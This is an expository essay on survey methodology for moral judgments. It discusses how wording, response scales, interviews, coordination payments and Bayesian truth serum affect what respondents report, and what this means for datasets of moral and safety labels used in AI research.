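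Murray and colleagues think the cases were the problem, because an act that seems wrong in a trolley dilemma usually seems forbidden too. They therefore wrote vignettes about acts that are selfish but within a person's rights. In one, a plane passenger refuses to swap seats so that two newlyweds can sit together. In another, a man mows his lawn early on a Sunday although he knows it will probably wake the neighbours. Philosophers call such acts suberogatory, meaning bad to do but not forbidden.

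On average, participants rated these acts as both wrong and permissible. On 100-point sliders, the mean ratings were about 8 points towards "wrong" and 13 points towards "permissible" from the point the researchers treated as indifference. Similar splits did not appear in sacrificial dilemmas. The vignettes described completed acts and participants answered on sliders, the two features Malle suspected of hiding the difference between these judgments, so neither feature always hides it.

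In later experiments, participants who thought more strongly that the agent had a right to act as they did also rated the act as more permissible, but there was no sign that they rated it as less wrong. Judgments of the agent's character predicted ratings of wrongness but not of permissibility. "Wrong but permissible" can therefore sensibly mean something like "you were entitled to do that, but a better person wouldn't have". Because the figures are averages, they don't show how many individuals judged the same act both wrong and permissible. The split may also be smaller for the nurse than for the man with the lawnmower, because few people would say that a nurse has a right to lie to her patients.

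### "Is it acceptable?" and "Would you do it?"

With all of these terms, respondents are still assessing somebody's act. When asked "Would you do it?", they state an intention or predict their own behavior. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, each of the 240 students answered both questions about every dilemma, always starting with "Is it acceptable?" They called the sacrifice acceptable 43% of the time and said they would make it 51% of the time. Some of them were therefore willing to do what they had just called unacceptable. Kahane and Shackel discuss the opposite pattern, in which more people approved of the act than said they would do it.

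The direction of the difference depended on who would die. When the victim was a stranger, the figures were 50% for "acceptable" and 58% for "would do". When the victim was a parent, child or sibling, they fell to 38% and 30%. This pattern would be expected if the "would do" question measures expected conduct, since few people could bring themselves to sacrifice a close relative. According to the detailed results, saving more people raised both kinds of answer equally, although the abstract reports no effect.

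Two later experiments found other influences on what people say they would do. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students answered both questions about ten moral dilemmas. Those with stronger psychopathic traits, especially a lack of emotional response, were more likely to say they would make the sacrifice, but their traits did not predict what they called acceptable. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* used a triage case and varied how plausible the proposed action was. Participants were more willing to choose the action when it was plausible, but plausibility had no significant effect on their moral judgments.

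A significant effect on one question but not the other is fairly weak evidence that the two effects differ, since the second may have been too small to detect. The result about close relatives is stronger, because the researchers tested the difference between the two answers directly. Even that result is complicated by the fixed order of the questions, because a student who has just said whether an act is acceptable may assume that "Would you do it?" is asked to get a new answer.

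### "Knows" and "really knows"

*Survey-Driven Romanticism* (Cullen, 2009) reports a series of experiments on that kind of assumption. The cases are about knowledge rather than morality, so they show how people respond to survey questions, not how they judge right and wrong. Experimental philosophers had asked in earlier surveys whether a character "really knows" something or "only believes" it. Cullen replaced these options with "knows" and "does not know".

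In one case, a falling rock hits a man called Charles and rewires his brain so that he is always right about the temperature, though he has no idea of this. He comes to believe that it is 71 degrees in his room, and it is. When the options included "really knows", 28% of respondents chose it, but 57% of those given the plainer options said that he "knows". In another case, Bob's friend Jill has owned a Buick for years, so he thinks she drives an American car. Someone has stolen the Buick, and Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. In the first group 29% said that Bob "really knows", and in the second 42% said that he "knows".

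Cullen also compared a forced choice with a rating scale. Cullen asked respondents whether people two thousand years ago, who had excellent reasons to think the Earth was flat, knew that it was flat. Given two options, 86% chose "No, they did not know" over "Yes, they knew". On a seven-point scale with these answers at its ends, only 34% chose the "No" end. For Bob and the Buick, 71% chose "only believes" when they had two options, and 32% chose the corresponding end of a five-point scale.

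These pairs of figures exaggerate the difference, because people who lean towards "No" can choose a point short of the end on the scale. For the flat Earth question, Cullen gives a fairer comparison by counting everyone on the "Yes" side of the scale and half of those in the middle. By that count, 44% leaned towards "Yes", compared with 14% in the forced choice, so the format still made a large difference. It also affected confidence. More than half of the people who had to choose were "very confident" of their answer, compared with 35% of those who used the scale.

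The respondents chose the surveys themselves on a quiz website, and 72% were of high-school age, so the percentages are a poor guide to what adults in general think. The comparisons between wordings are more trustworthy because Cullen repeated the experiments and got similar results. However, people who choose to answer quizzes may be unusually sensitive to wording.

### Working out what the asker means

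In Cullen's explanation, a survey is a conversation in which only the researcher can ask questions. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners assume speakers are trying to be relevant and to say as much as the listener needs. A puzzled respondent can't ask the researcher to explain, so they look for clues in the wording, the answer options and the surrounding questions.

The numbers on a rating scale can change how people interpret its labels, as an experiment by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz shows. Respondents rated their success in life from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale was numbered from 0 to 10, 34% placed themselves below the midpoint, compared with only 13% when it was numbered from −5 to +5. "Not at all successful" can mean that a person has achieved nothing remarkable or that they have failed, and the negative numbers suggested failure.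 Someone with an ordinary career could truthfully give a low answer on the first scale and a higher one on the second without seeing their life any differently.

The account also fits the knowledge cases. The word "really" suggests a stricter standard than usual. In another of Cullen's surveys, many students who answered "only believes" explained that nobody can ever truly know anything. Most philosophers give the same answer about such cases, but the students' reason would rule out all knowledge. A rating scale may suggest that the researcher considers the question complicated, which would encourage people to look for complications.

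Something similar may explain the effect of "morally" in the experiment by O'Hara and colleagues. The adverb had its clearest effect on the vignettes about sloppy eating, where it lowered the average rating from 4.09 to 3.37. Participants could take "wrong" or "inappropriate" alone to cover bad manners, but could infer from "morally" that the researcher meant something more serious. The adverb made no detectable difference to ratings of deceit, perhaps because a lie to a dying patient is a moral matter on either reading.

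Groups may interpret a question differently even if they agree about the case. Cullen cites evidence that Chinese respondents pay more attention to conversational norms than Western respondents do. If one group gives more weight to the word "really" than another, the two groups will answer the same questionnaire differently, and a researcher could mistake this for a difference in what they believe. Annotators from two countries who disagree about a moral label may also be interpreting the question differently.

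Cullen tried to test the account by telling respondents why they were seeing two questions. Earlier researchers had reported that people were more willing to say that Charles knows the temperature if they had first read about Dave, who gets a "special feeling" about coin flips and is right half the time. They took this as a sign that intuitions are unstable. Cullen suspected that respondents thought they were supposed to compare the two men, and Charles does look knowledgeable next to Dave. Cullen therefore told people that the researchers were trying out two questions, only one of which might go into the final survey, and asked them to consider each independently. On a five-point scale, the 26 people who read about Dave first gave Charles an average of 2.58, and the 24 who started with Charles gave him 2.50.

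This is weak evidence that the instruction removed the effect. With so few people, the margin of error on each average was almost half a point either way, about as large as the effect Cullen hoped to eliminate. Cullen also had no comparison group in the same cafés that read about Dave first without the instruction. Much larger replications have since mostly failed to find the original effect even without the instruction, so there may have been little effect to remove. The main evidence for the conversational account comes from the experiments with wordings and scales.

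### Whether one wording is the right one

If "really" raises the standard, both groups may have answered their own question correctly. The gap between 28% and 57% therefore does not show that "knows" is the neutral wording and "really knows" the biased one. A philosopher can still prefer "knows" because theories of knowledge are about what that word means, but that preference rests on the purpose of the survey and not on the result.

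Choosing between wordings is harder with moral terms, because "wrong", "permissible" and "blameworthy" are all ordinary words and none is a distorted version of another. Even if two wordings produce the same answers, that doesn't show that either one measures moral judgment. Answers to "forbidden" and "impermissible" might match perfectly because both words made people think of the law.

Response scales raise the same problem. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026) applies ideas from psychophysics, the study of how people turn sensations into judgments of magnitude, to moral ratings. It discusses a recent experiment on moral luck, which concerns people who do the same thing but cause different amounts of harm by chance. Changing the response scale essentially reversed the experiment's conclusion. Deciding which conclusion to accept requires a theory of how people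 translate their judgments into points on each scale, because the ratings alone show only that the two conclusions conflict.

In the nurse's case, the best wording depends on how the answers will be used. A hospital writing a policy needs to know whether people think such lies should be permitted, while a disciplinary panel is more interested in how much blame people think she deserves. The schoolteacher thinks the lie was wrong but would forgive it, so she could tell the panel that the nurse deserves very little blame and still want the policy to forbid such lies. A dataset that labeled either answer only as her "moral judgment" would lose that distinction.

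## Interviews and written explanations of answers

A researcher who wants to know what respondents meant by calling the nurse's lie "wrong" can ask them. Survey designers do this in cognitive interviews, where they try out a question on a few people and then ask them to put it in their own words, say what "wrong" meant to them, and explain how they arrived at their answer. In a think-aloud interview, respondents say what they are thinking while they answer, so they have less to reconstruct later. Many researchers settle for a cheaper method, a box where respondents write why they answered as they did.

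The main weakness of these methods is that people may make up an explanation after they answer and sincerely believe it. Someone who immediately feels that the nurse's lie was wrong might say that the patient could have written to his son, even though they thought of this only when the interviewer asked for a reason. Thinking aloud shortens the delay between judgment and explanation, but having to talk may make people reason more than they otherwise would.

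Explanations are therefore better evidence of how people understood a question than of what caused their answer. If a respondent says the lie was wrong because the nurse could lose her licence, he was probably thinking about professional rules, even if some other feeling made him tick the box.

### Questions about whether morality is objective

Some of the clearest evidence of misreading comes from surveys on whether ordinary people think morality is objective, meaning roughly that an act can be right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. Participants typically say whether an act is wrong, learn that someone else disagrees, and then say whether both of them could be correct or one must be mistaken. Researchers count "both could be correct" as a sign of relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a person or a culture.

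In a well-known survey of this kind, Goodwin and Darley also asked participants why they thought the other person disagreed. They excluded 7 of 102 responses because the participant had not imagined a genuine moral disagreement. In *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, Bush and Moss (2020) reclassified 100 of these explanations. They counted an explanation as fitting the intended reading if it attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral attitudes, such as different values. They found that 41% fitted, 44% did not, and 15% were unclear.

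Many of the unintended explanations were about exceptions. One participant thought that anyone who saw nothing wrong with robbing a bank must be imagining a robbery in extreme circumstances. In that case the two people are judging different robberies, and both could be correct even if morality is objective. The unclear explanations included remarks that the other person had misplaced their conscience or had a different upbringing.

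The percentages come only from coding by the first author, who was arguing that misunderstanding is widespread. The jump from 7% to 44%, on almost the same explanations, shows how much the percentage depends on the coder's rule. A participant who imagined an exceptional robbery may have understood the question but refused to believe that anyone would defend an ordinary robbery. Either way, it would be a mistake to record "both could be correct" as relativism.

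Other participants seem to answer a question about what anyone can know. Bush and Moss cite a study by Beebe in which 45% of US participants said that two people who disagree about whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday could both be correct. Only 8% said this about whether New York is further north than Los Angeles. The 45% probably meant that either person might be right, since nobody can check, rather than that the truth about Caesar is relative. Children have given this reason explicitly. When Wainryb and colleagues asked why two people could both be right about an uncertain fact, such as why a dog had left its food, 66% of nine-year-olds appealed to uncertainty.

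Some surveys instead ask people whether they agree with general statements, such as "What is moral varies on the basis of context and society." A relativist would agree, but so would someone who only means that moral beliefs differ between societies. Bush and Moss found a similar confusion when they asked 57 US adults what it means to say that moral truth is objective. Twenty-three (40%) described something close to the opposite, for instance that everyone has their own view of what is moral. Others said it means judging without bias, which is a normal use of "objective" but not the one the researchers meant.

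Both authors coded these 57 answers. After discussing their differences, one classed three answers as showing the intended meaning and 45 as unintended, while the other classed none as intended and 44 as unintended. They agreed on 91.2% of the answers (a kappa of 0.764), but apparently only after the discussion, and neither was a neutral judge. A neutral coder would still have to reverse a great many of these decisions to conclude that most respondents understood the word.

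Before the main survey in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) ran a pilot study asking what people mean by moral truth. The written explanations revealed serious misunderstandings, so the main survey began by explaining the difference between making a moral judgment and making a claim about the nature of morality. Participants had to pass attention checks, answer comprehension questions and explain some of their answers. The researchers excluded 55 of the 172 participants, partly for poor performance on the checks and partly for other signs of carelessness, such as explanations copied from Wikipedia.

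Of the remaining 117 participants, 97% correctly stated the difference between the two kinds of claim at the first attempt. But only 35% of the students and 69% of the online workers sorted all 14 example sentences correctly the first time. Participants then rejected objective moral truth in 77% of their answers about morality in general and 89% of their answers about particular moral claims. Pölzler and Wright take the checks and explanations as evidence that these answers reflect real views about objectivity.

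The explanations they quote leave some room for doubt. One participant wrote that "senses of morality" come from sources such as culture and personal experience. That could express relativism, but it could equally be about where people get their moral beliefs, which an objectivist can accept. Teaching participants also changes what the survey measures. Bush and Moss point out that the survey may then show what people would think after some training in philosophy, not what they thought before. Pölzler and Wright reply that without such help people may have no definite view to measure. If so, the answers people gave without training were largely non-attitudes.

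We can't assume that 44% of people also misread "Was the nurse wrong?", because people often ask one another questions like that, whereas few have ever wondered whether moral truth depends on what anyone thinks. The rates also come from small samples and particular questions, so they are a poor guide even to other surveys about objectivity.

### Readers who don't believe the story

The participant who could not imagine anyone defending an ordinary bank robbery was doubting what the researcher had told him. Psychologists have argued for years about whether similar doubt explains people's answers to a story about incest. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday, have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Haidt, Bjorklund and Murphy asked people whether this was OK and challenged those who condemned it, pointing out that nobody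 had been harmed. At first 20% said it was OK, and by the end only 32% did. Many of the others eventually said they just knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why.

Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. In his view, people feel a flash of revulsion, judge the act wrong because of it, and then look for reasons, which they may not find. On this reading, when people keep their judgment after the interviewer refutes their reasons, it shows that they made up those reasons afterwards.

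Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that people did have reasons, because they never believed that nobody was harmed. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students gave an average of 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, but only 25 to the claim that the siblings' relationship would not suffer, and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

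Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students in much the same way as Haidt's team. Twenty-one said the siblings' act was not OK. The students could pick reasons from a list, which included the harm that the act *could* have done. The interviewer then argued that everything had gone well and ended by calling it "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". None of the 21 changed their verdict, but the average number of listed reasons they gave fell from 2.04 to 0.28. During the interview, 15 of them chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, so an observer would have called them dumbfounded.

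Yet all 21 then said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all 17 admitted that they had not been justified in dropping their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur. About a third could not explain the inconsistency.

This is good evidence that an interviewer can talk people out of stating reasons they still hold, but weaker evidence that those reasons produced the verdict. Disgust at the act may have made it hard for students to believe in a happy ending, and students who had just been caught in an inconsistency had an incentive to blame the interviewer. A further study with 53 students dealt with part of this problem by asking for the moral judgment four weeks before asking about harm. Students who doubted that the relationship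 would survive were more likely to have condemned the act, and once the researchers took this doubt into account, self-reported disgust no longer clearly predicted the verdict. But this correlation can't show whether the doubt came before the verdict or after it.

Only 14 of the 53 students both accepted that the act was harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Ten of these 14 had said that the act was OK. The researchers interviewed the other four. One changed her verdict, and another gave up the principle about harm. A third explained that by "not OK" he had only meant that society disapproves of the act, though he himself did not. The fourth kept condemning the act without resolving the conflict. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, or about 2%. But the other 39 could not have counted as dumbfounded, because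 they had a reason to object, so 1 in 14 is arguably the fairer figure. With so few people, neither figure is a reliable estimate of the rate elsewhere.

Whether people can give reasons also depends on what they have to justify. Uhlmann and Zhu found that participants were dumbfounded less often when defending a judgment of the person who committed a harmless but offensive act than when defending a judgment of the act itself.

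### What a choice between two patients leaves out

AI researchers often learn people's moral preferences from unexplained choices between two options. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 US adults to find out what such choices leave out. Participants discussed which facts about patients should matter when a hospital allocates a kidney. They then chose between two patients three times. The patients could differ in the years of life they would gain, dependents, obesity, working hours, time on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

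In the third comparison, 12 of the 20 chose patient A. One of them felt that the pros and cons cancelled out and went by time on the waiting list. Another was thinking of A's dependent, who could lose a parent as a young adult instead of as a child if A lived ten more years. This respondent added that they "wouldn't sleep well" after deciding. A dataset of choices would record both answers as A, without the reasons.

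Participants sometimes weighed the same fact for different reasons. Some counted a history of smoking or drinking against patients because it might predict poor care of the new kidney, while others held patients responsible for their past conduct. The two groups would probably disagree about a patient who quit smoking years ago.

Models of such choices often assume that people add up points:

score = *w*₁ × years gained + *w*₂ × dependents + *w*₃ × years waiting + …

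Each *w* is a fixed weight, so a second dependent adds as much as the first. One participant rejected this, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether one child suffers it or two, and considered only whether the patient had any dependents. Researchers who saw this participant choose only between patients with one and two dependents might conclude that dependents didn't matter to the participant. Half of the participants used a threshold or some other rule that simple addition can't capture. Others gave a fact more weight in some comparisons than in others, for example by considering waiting time only when the patients were otherwise similar.

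The interviews revealed doubts and changes of mind that a forced choice does not record. Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a factor was relevant. One first said that working hours shouldn't matter, but then began to treat them as a sign of how well the patient would live after the transplant. Six expressed uncertainty, and some wanted more information that might have changed their choice.

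The interviews show that these things happen, but not how often. Even if the 20 participants had been a random sample of the public, four out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%. The researchers had also picked the second and third comparisons because people in an earlier study often changed their answers to them, so participants may have been more hesitant than usual. The conversation may have caused some of the changes, since two participants reconsidered dependents when asked for their reasons. Participants could also report only the considerations they noticed. Most said that weighing the facts described their approach well, but they could not give precise weights, and many confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

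### Comments beside a safety label

Written comments are much cheaper than interviews, so researchers can collect them from hundreds of annotators. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate how harmful AI-generated images were and let them add comments. The 1,000 images came from a collection of prompts that people had written to make image generators produce unsafe pictures.

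The annotators left 5,372 comments. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to look for moral sentiment, such as concern about care, equality or purity, and found it in 24.4% of the comments, 7.0% of the prompts and none of the task's instructions. Annotators therefore raised moral concerns that the instructions and most of the prompts did not express. For example, when a prompt asked for signs of an early pregnancy, one annotator objected to the image's nudity and to its favouring one ethnicity. The gap between comments and prompts is less surprising than it looks, because comments usually evaluate the pictures that prompts describe.

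In their comments, some annotators also doubted stipulated facts, as in the story of Julie and Mark. One prompt described a sleeping man covered in red paint. Some annotators accepted this, but others saw a man covered in blood, and 28 gave violence as a reason for finding the image harmful. An annotator who chose "violent" could therefore have disbelieved the prompt, or believed it but thought the picture looked violent anyway.

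The 24.4% figure is the share of comments that GPT-4o classed as moral, not the share of annotators who reasoned morally. A third of annotators left no comments, while the 90 most active wrote more than 20 each, at least 35% of the total. Only 16.8% of ratings had comments, so about 4% of all ratings came with a comment classed as moral. Annotators who skipped the comment box may have had the same concerns.

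## One's own judgment and beliefs about other people's

The student who said "not OK" about Julie and Mark meant only that society disapproves. His answer was sincere, but on a form it would have looked like his own moral judgment. Researchers can separate people's own judgments from their beliefs about other people's by asking about both, but they then have to choose among several possible questions about other people.

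### Four questions about the nurse's lie

In *Norms in the Wild*, Bicchieri (2016) distinguishes between a person's own view of how people should behave, their beliefs about what others think, and their beliefs about what others do. The table applies these distinctions to the nurse's lie. The last row is a question that often ends up in surveys but is not part of Bicchieri's scheme.

| Question | Bicchieri's term | What the schoolteacher might say |
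|---|---|---|
| Should nurses tell such lies? | Personal normative belief | "No" |
| What do others think nurses should do? | Normative expectation | "Most people would forgive it" |
| What do nurses commonly do? | Empirical expectation | "I expect many of them lie" |
| What would others answer on this form? | – | "Most will tick 'wrong', because the story says 'falsely'" |

Bicchieri says that a social norm exists when enough people in a group prefer to follow a rule provided they expect that others will follow it and that others think they should follow it too. The schoolteacher's objection to the lie doesn't depend on such expectations, since she would still object if every nurse in the country disagreed with her.

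Her prediction of how people will fill in the form also differs from her belief about what they think, because it has to allow for people misreading questions or ticking the answer that looks better. For some datasets of moral judgments, annotators estimated how many people would agree with a judgment, but that question doesn't specify whether to predict people's opinions or their answers. "Is this socially acceptable?" is even vaguer, because a respondent could reasonably read it as any of the first three questions.

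### Paying people to match one another

If a survey just asks what others think, respondents have little reason to work it out and may give their own view instead. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber paid participants to answer correctly. The 199 participants read about someone dividing $10 with a stranger and rated each possible division from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenter then picked one division at random, and participants earned an extra $5 or $10 if their rating of it was the most common in the session.

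Some participants read about two people, one of whom starts with all $10 and can give some to the other. Other participants read that both people start with $5 and one of them can give money to the other or take it. The possible final amounts are the same in both versions. In the table, −1 means that everyone chose "very inappropriate" and 1 means that everyone chose "very appropriate".

| Final amounts | Starting with $10 and $0 | Starting with $5 each |
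|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | Give nothing: −0.80 | Take $5: −0.90 |
| $8 and $2 | Give $2: −0.44 | Take $3: −0.67 |
| $6 and $4 | Give $4: 0.14 | Take $1: −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | Give $5: 0.87 | Take nothing: 0.93 |

Participants therefore expected one another to judge taking more harshly than failing to give, even when the stranger ended up with the same amount.

The payment is meant to elicit shared norms, because it gives people no reason to report a private view. Someone who sees nothing wrong with keeping all $10 earns more by ticking "very inappropriate" if that is what most people will tick. But the others are guessing too, so everyone needs an answer they can all expect one another to think of. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an answer a focal point. Krupka and Weber assume that a commonly recognised norm will serve as the focal point. They left out a neutral option because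 people might have converged on the middle of the scale instead.

When there is no clear norm, the ratings scatter. For giving away the whole $10, 43% chose "very appropriate" and 26% "very inappropriate".

Strictly speaking, the method measures what people expect others to answer. It measures what they expect others to *think* only if they use the norm to make their guess. Krupka and Weber support that assumption with evidence about behavior. They model a person's satisfaction with an action as

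*u* = *V*(money) + γ × *N*

where *N* is the action's average rating and γ is how much the person cares about norms. Differences in the ratings explained nearly all the changes in what other participants did with real money across several versions of the game. On average, people would give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate rather than inappropriate. If the ratings reflected only a convention about filling in forms, it would be hard to see why they predicted this.

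Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, found that ratings of selfishness did not depend on whether the rater was the one dividing the money, the one receiving it or a bystander, even though the person dividing it stood to gain from selfishness.

The researcher also has to tell participants whose answers to match. *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) used tipping and punctuality, for which norms differ between countries. People born inside and outside the United States had to match the answers of either someone from their own university or someone selected by place of birth. Similarly, an immigrant nurse could know what colleagues in both countries would say about lying to dying patients, but if she were asked what "most people" would say, she wouldn't know which country's answer to report.

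### Agreeing on the letter of a rule

If a case involves a written rule, people can converge on its wording as a focal point, as well as on a norm. Suppose a rule forbids driving after any use of alcohol. Its wording covers a driver who has used an alcohol-based mouthwash, which hardly defeats the rule's purpose, but not a driver who has taken ecstasy, which does defeat it.

*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen et al., 2022), a project with 5,794 participants across 15 countries, found that people mostly went by the letter of a rule. Participants then played a coordination game. As Knobe describes it, they learned that another person had received the same case and that they could win money by giving the same answer, but they couldn't communicate with that person. This incentive moved answers further towards the letter of the rule.

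Knobe proposes that people are drawn to both readings and that the wish to agree with others decides which one they choose. He suggests that this wish influences them even without payment, because people want a law to mean the same thing to everyone. The experiment fits this account, but it doesn't show that participants were drawn to both readings. Someone who was sure that the mouthwash driver had done nothing wrong might say "violation" just to win the money. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to ask the same participants for their own reading as well.

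Later experiments showed that people can also coordinate using a partner's earlier judgments. In the University of Tartu's *Law's Many Users* (2025), a collection of conference abstracts, Issina-Shorman, Hannikainen and Heintz report on 176 people who played again with a partner they had already matched. Participants were more likely to call the mouthwash case a violation and the ecstasy case no violation if that partner had followed the letter of the rule rather than its purpose. In a second experiment, with 175 people and a new rule, the effect persisted for partners who had followed the letter but disappeared for those who had followed the purpose.

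An annotation project that pays or keeps annotators based on how often they agree with each other gives them a similar incentive. If the nurse's hospital has a written policy against false statements, annotators trying to match each other could settle on "wrong" because of the policy, whatever they themselves think of her.

### Misjudging what others think

People can badly misjudge one another's views. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most members of a group privately hold a view but believe that most of the others reject it. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found a clear case among 500 young married men in Riyadh. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. When offered a reward for accurately guessing how many others in their session had agreed, nearly three-quarters guessed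 too low.

The researchers then told half of the men the true figure. Of these, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the men who weren't told. Some men had evidently been holding back because of what they believed about others. If a developer had asked these men only what people in Riyadh think about women working, the labels would have understated the support the men themselves expressed.

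People who make a choice also tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who choose differently. Ross, Greene and House (1977), who named this the false consensus effect, asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sandwich board. Those who agreed estimated that 62% of other students would agree, while those who refused estimated that 33% would.

Some of the 29-point gap may be reasonable because, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out, your own choice is evidence about people like you. Suppose that at first every share of students who would agree, from 0% to 100%, seems equally likely to you. If you then count your own choice as one observation, your best estimate of that share becomes two-thirds if you would agree and one-third if you would refuse. Two rational students who made opposite choices would therefore differ by 33 points. Later experiments did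 find a real bias, because people give their own answer more weight than the answer of a randomly chosen stranger.

The same group can make both errors, even though they sound like opposites. Suppose 80 out of 100 people find the nurse's lie acceptable. Those 80 guess that 55% of the group find it acceptable, and the other 20 guess 40%. Everyone underestimates how many accept the lie, but those who accept it guess higher than those who don't.

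### Bayesian truth serum

Because people's own opinions influence their guesses about others, a researcher can use the guesses to reward honesty about the opinions. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, proposed a way to do this. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. Someone who gave answer *k* then scores

score = ln(*x*ₖ / *g*ₖ) + α × Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

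Here *x* is the actual share of respondents giving an answer, *g* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it (the *n*th root of the product of *n* predictions), and *p* is the respondent's own prediction. The first term is positive if the respondent's answer is more common than people predicted. The second term adds up the errors in the respondent's predictions over all answers *j*, weighted by α. It is zero if the predictions are perfect and negative otherwise.

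At first sight the first term seems to encourage people to bet on an underrated answer. An invented example shows why honesty can be the better bet. Suppose everyone starts out thinking it equally likely that 80% of people find the nurse's lie wrong or that only 40% do. People who find it wrong themselves take that as evidence for the higher figure. By Bayes' rule they give it a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or two-thirds, and predict that 67% will answer "wrong". The others give it a probability of one-quarter and predict 50%. If everyone answers honestly, the first term comes out as follows:

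| Answer | If 80% find it wrong | If 40% find it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 0.24 | −0.34 |
| "Not wrong" | −0.59 | 0.34 |

People who find the lie wrong can expect ⅔ × 0.24 − ⅓ × 0.34, or about 0.05, for saying so, but −0.28 for saying "not wrong". People who don't find it wrong can expect 0.11 for an honest answer and −0.19 for a dishonest one. Everyone does best by answering honestly, as long as the others do too.

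The scoring rule can make sense even if the moral question has no correct answer. But it requires people who share an opinion to draw roughly the same conclusion from it about what everyone else thinks, which is doubtful for contested moral questions. A hospice nurse and a priest may both think the lie is wrong, but they know very different people and so could make very different predictions.

The incentive also weakens if people can foresee the result. Suppose 60% answer "wrong" but everyone predicts 75%. "Wrong" then scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, and "not wrong" scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. Anyone who expected this result would score higher by answering "not wrong", whatever they thought of the nurse. Even an honest answer may be only a first reaction.

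### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use the same two pieces of information to find the correct answer when the majority may be mistaken. They choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly answer "yes". Those who know it isn't the capital expect others to make this mistake, so they predict many "yes" answers. Those who make the mistake expect few people to disagree. On average, people therefore underestimate how many will answer "no", so the method selects "no" even if most people answered "yes".

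Applied to the nurse, the rule works like this:

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 60% | 75% | −15 points |
| "Not wrong" | 40% | 25% | +15 points |

A majority vote would record the lie as wrong, whereas the surprisingly popular answer is "not wrong".

Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, doubt that Bayesian truth serum suits subjective judgments of social media posts, because they think it needs experts to agree on a single truth. The objection applies better to the surprisingly popular rule. In the Pennsylvania case, the minority knows something the majority doesn't and also understands the majority's mistake. Using the rule on a moral question requires believing that there is a right answer and that the people who have found it understand the others better than the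 others understand them.

That is sometimes plausible. An early opponent of slavery knew that most people accepted it, while many of those people may have had little idea how many opponents there were. But members of an eccentric sect also know that most people disagree with them. Suppose that 30% of a town's landlords privately think it is fine to turn away tenants because of their ethnicity, and everyone expects the figure to be 15%. "Fine" would then be the surprisingly popular answer, but this would show only that prejudice is more common than people thought.

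For moral questions, the difference between actual and predicted shares is better evidence of how well people know one another's opinions than of who is right. If 40% think the nurse did nothing wrong and people expect only 25%, that opinion is more common than people realize. Those who hold it may keep quiet, or those who condemn her may talk more.

### Predicting what offends another political group

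For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) asked about 750 US annotators for both kinds of answer about 2,310 YouTube comments on political news, including 600 that mentioned abortion and 600 that mentioned guns. About 20 annotators rated each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. They said how offensive they found the comment and how offensive they thought people from each of the other two groups would find it. The researchers call the predicted reaction vicarious offense.

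They then compared the groups' majority answers using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters. Like Fleiss' kappa, it is 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

| Comparison | General comments | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats' own answers and Republicans' predictions of them | 0.38 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Democrats' own answers and Independents' predictions of them | 0.46 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
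| The two groups' predictions about Democrats | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Republicans' own answers and Democrats' predictions of them | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Republicans' own answers and Independents' predictions of them | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| The two groups' predictions about Republicans | 0.49 | 0.01 | −0.04 |

On the abortion comments, Republicans and Independents largely agreed about what would offend Democrats, but their predictions matched what Democrats reported no better than chance. A developer who hired only Republicans and Independents to label comments as "offensive to Democrats" would see reasonable agreement and have no sign that the labels were wrong. The annotators may have shared a stereotype of Democrats, but they were not asked how they made their predictions.

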